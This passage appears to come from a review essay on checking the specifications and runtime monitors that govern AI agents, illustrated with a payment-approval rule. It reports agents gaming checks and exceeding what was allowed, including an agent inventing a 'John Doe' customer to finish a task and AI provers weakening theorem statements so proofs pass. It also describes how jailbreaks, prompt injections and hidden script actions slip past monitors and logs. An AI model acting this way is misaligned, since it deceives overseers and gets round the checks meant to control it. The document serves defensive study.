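The puzzle argument fails against a filter with as much computing time as the model, because that filter can solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that a company with such a filter could use it instead of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was aligned. But a filter only answers yes or no, so a company might reasonably trust a system to judge emails even if it would not trust the same system to make payments. The main drawback is the cost of running two large models for every reply.

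A filter could also read the model's internal activity, a case the theorem excludes. Once the model has solved the puzzle, the instruction must be present somewhere in that activity, and the filter might find it there without solving the puzzle itself.

Tests on ordinary attacks give some support to this idea. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares models' refusals with detectors that read the models' internal activity. On prompts designed to get past refusals, the refusals had F1 scores below 0.5, while the detectors scored between 0.85 and 0.98, so the models' activity still contained signs of harm that their answers no longer reflected.

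*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests such detectors on kinds of attack absent from their training, using 13 benchmarks and three open models. Detection improved by up to about 4 points out of 100 when the researchers added a request to classify the prompt and then read the model's activity. Meaningless labels helped about as much as "malicious" and "benign", except at strict thresholds, where the real labels made the detector more precise.

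These measurements don't provide a guarantee, and Glukhov and colleagues expect one to be hard to establish for detectors that use internal activity. An attacker who knows the detector can try to fool it and the model at the same time. The model may also contain an undetectable backdoor.

The designer can instead restrict what people may write. Ball and colleagues' theorem applies only when harmful prompts can be hidden among a large variety of harmless ones. If customers choose one of 50 complaints from a menu, and ordinary code looks up their order, the company can check every prompt in advance. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar scheme and note that it turns the model into something like a large lookup table. That may be acceptable for refunds, but customers with unusual problems will still need to write to someone.

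## Testing whether the specification excludes what was meant

Suppose the company has proved that its software obeys every formula in the specification, and a monitor blocks any step that would break one. Both the proof and the monitor rely on the formulas, so if a formula doesn't match what the finance department meant, the agent can do what the department wanted to rule out and still pass every check. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. They rank translating requirements without changing their meaning among the field's most important open problems.

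### Four faults in the approval rule

The finance department's rule is that the agent may pay more than €1,000 only with the department's approval. The word "only" is easy to get backwards, and a hurried translator might write:

□ ∀p ∀a ( approve(p, a) → ◇ pay(p, a) )

This formula requires the agent to make every payment that the department approves. An agent can satisfy it and also pay anyone else. Li and colleagues give a subtler example of mistranslation from their tests of VIGIL, which uses a language model to turn written instructions into rules. The instructions restricted bulk calendar changes. The model left out the word "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

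A formula can also be vacuously true, meaning that it holds in every run because its condition never occurs. Suppose the supplier of the payment tool renames the command from "pay" to "transfer", and nobody updates the predicate. Then pay(p, a) is false at every step, so the approval rule holds however much the agent transfers. A verifier would report success, as Dafny did for the empty rule in the PocketFlow experiment. VIGIL treats any condition on an action missing from the run as false. This is correct for a ban on network access when the run has none, but wrong when the action's name is misspelt, so VIGIL reports clauses that it can't connect to anything in the run.

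Another fault arises when someone derives the specification from the code. Suppose a programmer added a shortcut that skips the approval check for invoices marked "urgent". If the company asks a language model to write a specification from this code, the model may write that payments above €1,000 need either an approval or an urgent mark. The proof will succeed, since the code does exactly that. But any clerk can mark an invoice urgent, and the finance department never agreed to the exception.

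A correct formula can also miss a violation if the log lacks the relevant event. Suppose the payment tool accepts a file listing payments, and the log records the upload but not the payments inside. The agent can then pay forty suppliers €5,000 each without producing a "pay" event. VIGIL missed a violation for this reason. A policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file, but the agent ran a script called secure_archive.py that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. Both steps happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace.

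Missing events can also make a rule too strict. The AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, so rules that required approval became plain bans. Kekatos and colleagues found that nobody has a chance to approve anything in AgentDojo, because the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. Better logging would not help. By contrast, in τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk where the agent must ask before it changes data, the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. If the company's finance department approves payments by telephone, those approvals will also be missing from the log, and the department probably needs a button that records each one.

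### Checking drafts against people's judgements

The simplest check is to write out some short runs, ask people which are acceptable, and compare their answers with which ones the formula allows. People should answer before they see any formula, because otherwise they may judge the runs by it. In the table, draft A is the original approval rule, draft B is the reversed version, and draft C has the exception for urgent invoices.

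| Run | Finance department | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance approves €1,200 and the agent pays it | fine | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The agent pays €1,200 without approval | forbidden | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| A clerk marks an invoice for €1,200 urgent and the agent pays without approval | forbidden | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Finance approves €1,200, the supplier cancels the order and the agent pays nothing | fine | accepts | rejects | accepts |
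| Finance approves €1,200, withdraws the approval and the agent pays anyway | forbidden | accepts | accepts | accepts |

All three drafts give the correct result on the first run, which is the one most people would think of first. The last run exposes the gap in draft A, where an approval never expires.

Agreement on a few runs proves little. If the finance department judged 30 runs drawn at random from real work and agreed with a formula on every one, by the rule of three they could still disagree on up to about 10% of all runs. Random runs also rarely include the unusual cases that cause trouble, so it makes sense to write some of those cases by hand.

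A designer can find out what the five runs fail to test by making small changes to draft A and checking whether any verdict changes. Software testers do the same with programs and call it mutation testing. Raising the limit to €10,000 changes the verdict on the second and third runs, so the runs test the limit. Changing "above €1,000" to "€1,000 or more" has no effect, because no run contains a payment of exactly €1,000. Dropping the amount from the approval also has no effect, because no run has the agent paying a different amount from the one the department approved. The designer should add a run for each of these two untested cases and ask the department about them.

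Replacing part of a formula with "false" helps to find vacuous rules. If the company does this to the approval in draft A, the rule becomes a ban on every payment above €1,000. If a month of stored runs satisfies even the ban, the predicate matched no such payment that month, and somebody should check whether the agent really made none. The same replacement would change no verdict on the AgentDojo logs, because they contain no approvals and the rules had already become plain bans. The verifier in *Soteria* applies a related test before an agent's plan runs, and rejects any plan with a branch that could never execute.

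A solver can search for a run that satisfies one draft and violates another. For draft A and the version that uses "since" to handle withdrawn approvals, the shortest such run has three steps: approve, withdraw, pay. The finance department can then decide whether that payment should be allowed without reading either formula.

The search should cover all possible runs, including hostile ones, because two drafts can agree on every stored run and still differ on others. Kekatos and colleagues tried two versions of the known-payee rule, and each flagged 70.0% of successful attacks on the banking tasks and 24.0% of harmless runs. The stored logs were therefore no basis for choosing between them, although the planted lines got past only the first version. Even an exhaustive search will miss a misreading that both drafts share, which is quite likely when the same language model wrote them.

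Translating the formula back into words takes little effort and works well for catching reversed rules. Someone who has not seen the original requirement turns the formula into English, and the finance department compares the two sentences. Draft B comes back as "the agent must make every payment that finance approves", and the department would notice the reversal immediately. A language model can do the translation, but it may infer the intended meaning from names like "approve" and "pay" and produce a sensible sentence that the formula doesn't support. Replacing the names with P and Q beforehand makes this less likely. The check can't reveal a renamed tool or a missing log entry, since those faults are outside the formula.

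None of these checks finds a requirement that nobody translated into a formula. *Soteria*'s developers therefore went through each written policy clause by clause and checked that every enforceable rule about changes to data had at least one formula. Formalising a policy took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. When they later audited the test results, they still found wrong and missing formulas.

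### Checking long policies and the log itself

A policy with dozens of rules and exceptions is too long for people to judge as a whole. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) wrote a policy of 24 rules for agents that run shell commands, then stated seven simpler requirements it had to meet. One is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start. They used a language model to write proofs that the policy guarantees all seven in runs of any length, and the proof checker Lean accepted them. If a policy fails such a requirement, the task becomes finding a run that breaks it. With this method, people have to judge seven requirements instead of 24 rules, although the requirements can be wrong too.

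Tether also reduces the problem of actions hidden inside scripts. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether blocks the second upload because overwriting the report gave it the inventory's "sensitive" label.

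This works only if Tether recognises every way of moving data. Sistla and colleagues tested that by generating file-copying jobs whose data flows they knew in advance and carrying out each step with a randomly chosen method. They then compared the verdict on the recorded events with the verdict on the known flows. They also had a language model attack the system in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the software, as the researchers closed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. A company could test its own log similarly by making a few payments through every route the tool offers and checking that each payment appears.

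### How accurately models translate

The lowest accuracy figures in the review by Dantas and colleagues come from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating text into a planning language. A description in this language lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, so that a planning program can search for a sequence of steps. GPT-4o produced valid-looking descriptions 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% were correct, so about three in four of the valid-looking ones described a different problem from the one in the text. Dantas and colleagues give 34.2% for the best model with extra training for the task.

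These percentages are weak evidence about current models or safety rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and *Planetarium* covers three toy worlds, such as stacking blocks, and tests descriptions of tasks, not of forbidden behaviour. The gap between valid and correct descriptions is more likely to carry over to other formal languages, because a program can reject a formula with a missing bracket but cannot detect one that means the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues report that models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, and that no study in their review got errors of meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

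Newer systems do much better where the requirement is already clear. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 test in which Claude Code wrote specifications for the programming problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. The researchers judged 98.8% of them arguably valid, and CLEVER's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version, also accepted 81.3%. The difference between these figures illustrates that people can disagree about what a specification should say even for a programming exercise. A staff handbook leaves more open to interpretation and has no reference version to compare a specification with.

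The form in which a model writes its translation also matters. When Li and colleagues removed the structured intermediate step from VIGIL's translation, the share of violations it caught fell by 5.5 percentage points. Without that step, the model more often wrote a rule banning one action outright when the instructions were about the order of several actions.

### Safe success rate and the "verifier tax"

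A specification can also fail its purpose by making the agent useless. The safe success rate counts only tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

If the office agent receives 100 requests, completes 60 and breaks a rule in 15 of those, its safe success rate is 45%.

The most discussed result in the review by Dantas and colleagues comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. *The Verifier Tax* tested two fairly small open models on 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. In one set-up, the model worked alone. In another, copies of the same model planned each step and checked it before it took effect. In a third, the checking copy also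 received the company's rules. The agent could revise a rejected action, with up to three attempts per turn. If the checker rejected all three, the last one went through anyway, but this happened in under 1.5% of the runs with a checker.

The table compares the first set-up with the third. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the safe success rate.

| Model and domain | Working alone | With a checker that has the rules |
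|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues list this finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the safe success rate. The table doesn't support that wording, because the rate was already close to zero without a checker and never fell when the researchers added one. The main drawback of adding a checker was token use, which rose to between 2.0 and 2.8 times as much. The study does show that blocking bad actions did very little to produce good ones. Sah and colleagues estimate that in nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled.

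The main unsafe route was to invent an identifier. In one run, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated shop accepted this, and the agent finished the task with full marks. This run came from the set-up with no checker, so the agent was getting round the customer's reluctance. The example is therefore weak evidence for the behaviour Dantas and colleagues describe, in which agents turn to such tricks after a monitor has blocked the legitimate path, though that may also happen.

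The 94%, which is for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, is also hard to reconcile with the other results. An audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of that model's runs there, and nearly every completed task was unsafe. If the checker had stopped 94% of everything the audit flagged, more tasks should have been completed safely. Most likely, the checker and the audit applied different rules. Sah and colleagues note that a checker that only reads text struggles to establish where an identifier came from, which is what the audit tested. (Taken literally, the audit's rule would also flag an order number that the customer had typed in, which may have inflated the count.) The best-known result about blocking may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the two specifications.

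Sah and colleagues propose a rule that ordinary code can check, namely that every identifier in a tool call must have appeared earlier in the run. For the office agent, with a second option for numbers that customers supply:

□ ∀i ( use(i) → ◆ ( returned(i) ∨ supplied(i) ) )

This would stop John Doe, though the supplied(i) part needs care, since an attacker can supply a number as easily as a customer can.

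An agent recovers more easily from a rejected action if it is told what to do instead. In one airline run, the agent tried to change a booking without checking the passenger's identity. The checker rejected the call and named the missing step, and the agent then asked for the passenger's details and completed the task safely. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted tool call as it writes the call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

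### How certain the review's figures are

Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine. Each claim started at "high" and lost one level for each of four possible weaknesses it had, such as resting on a single study or on a narrow kind of task. Seven of the nine ended at "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. These seven include the verifier tax and the figure of 24.8% to 34.2% for translation. The other two ended at "moderate". GRADE normally starts studies of this kind at "low", so these ratings are somewhat generous. A repeat search in September 2026 found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

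The same caution applies to the finding that the ProbGuard monitor cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. ProbGuard builds a statistical model from earlier runs and steps in when a violation becomes likely. The figure comes from one study of simulated household agents, so it is far less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks, but about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained. That might be acceptable for a robot that leaves the fridge open, but not for the office agent's payments.

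### Monitors tested against their own rules

*Soteria* reports no violations in 207 tasks with each of four models, and on average 1.7 times the success rate of the best competing method. The design almost guarantees the first result, because *Soteria* blocks every call that would break its formulas and then counts violations with the same formulas. A mistranslated rule would therefore never show up as a violation. The absence of violations shows that the software works as intended, but whether the formulas capture the airline's policy depends on the people who checked them.

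The success rates are better evidence, because the benchmarks measure whether the agent achieved the right result. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a safe success rate of 52% without a monitor and 88% with *Soteria*. On the shop tasks, the rate rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Sah and colleagues measured less than 6% on earlier versions of these domains, so agents under enforcement do not always have very low safe success rates. A verified plan helps because it shows a blocked agent what to do next.

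On *Soteria*'s third benchmark, which consists of long jobs with files and documents, the monitor increased the share of jobs Opus completed without a violation but reduced the share it completed overall. Without a monitor, Opus completed 30.2% of the jobs, but only 11.6% without a violation. With *Soteria*, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation.

The tests of the other monitors compare alarms with labels that don't come from the monitor's own formulas, so the results are better evidence of whether the rules match their purpose.

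| Monitor and test | Bad runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL, 152 labelled runs | 69 of 72 (95.8%) | 8 of 80 (10.0%) |
| Tether, two collections of coding tasks | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Five general rules, AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Five general rules, STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no harmless runs in the collection |

VIGIL's developers labelled the runs by hand, after a language model helped select them. 89.6% of VIGIL's alarms were correct, but almost half of the runs were bad. If 1 run in 100 were bad, the same error rates would make only about 9% of alarms correct. Li and colleagues also tried VIGIL on 216 runs with instruction packages that companies publish for agents, and confirmed 34 of its 44 alarms. In one case, the instructions required the agent to stop if a program was out of date, but it carried on. In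 another, the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors because NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries. A monitor can therefore help to find gaps in the written rules as well as breaches of them.

Tether's perfect score covers only the attacks that its rules can express. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, such as whether an agent's change to a file it is allowed to edit is malicious. They excluded these runs, along with those that used databases or background programs. They also revised the policy repeatedly after trying it on benchmark runs, so some of the 100% may come from tuning. A fairer comparison is with a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 that received the same policy and runs. It missed 37 of the 344 attacks but had a slightly lower false-alarm rate of 3.5%. It missed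 some attacks hidden inside scripts because it received only the command, not a record of what the script did.

The general rules in the last two rows come from Kekatos and colleagues. The rules flagged nearly a third of the harmless AgentDojo runs, too many for automatic blocking. Requiring a known payee instead of banning transfers in general cut false alarms on the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The rules would not always have stopped an attack in time, since an alarm came before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. Correcting two small errors in the predicates, the confusion between "ack" and "Slack" and a similar mistake about read-only tools, raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

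### Specifications when proofs are cheap

Until recently, the difficulty of producing proofs limited what anyone could verify, so a poor specification was often a secondary worry. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents produced a complete machine-checked proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. There was never any doubt about what the theorem says, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Lean's public library already contained a version of the statement to compare with. The finance department's rule has no existing version to compare with, and the people who know what it means have probably never written it down completely.

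When proofs take little effort to produce, it also becomes easier to prove the wrong statement without noticing. An AI system that has difficulty proving a theorem may weaken a condition or change a definition until the proof goes through, and Lean will accept it because the proof of the altered theorem is valid. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using independent tools to compare every finished proof with them. The company can do the same with its formulas. People approve them, and the system that writes the code and the proofs has no permission to edit them.

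This protects an approved formula from changes but doesn't make it right. A language model can also help get it right by drafting several formulas from the handbook, searching for runs on which they differ, and describing each run in a short story for the finance department to judge. The department can then spend its time on questions that only it can answer. It seems wise to keep the payment code away from the model that drafts the formulas, so that it can't copy the code's shortcut for urgent invoices. Another model can read the code afterwards and look for actions that the log doesn't record.

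Some properties need almost none of this work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken 20 person-years. One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

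This result is strong within its limits because it covers every input of the permitted size, including any an attacker might construct. "Memory error" also means much the same thing for every library, so nobody has to work out what each library is for, which is probably one reason the method could cover so many. But the result doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or programs that call the library in ways the test programs don't, so any of these could still cause a crash. Most importantly, the library could return a wrong answer every time without violating the property.

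Suppose the office agent's mail tool used a library with a proof like this to open attachments. If the tool called the library the way the test programs do, a malformed attachment within the size limit could not crash it with a memory error. The proof would still be valid even if the tool completed "Berg" with the wrong address.
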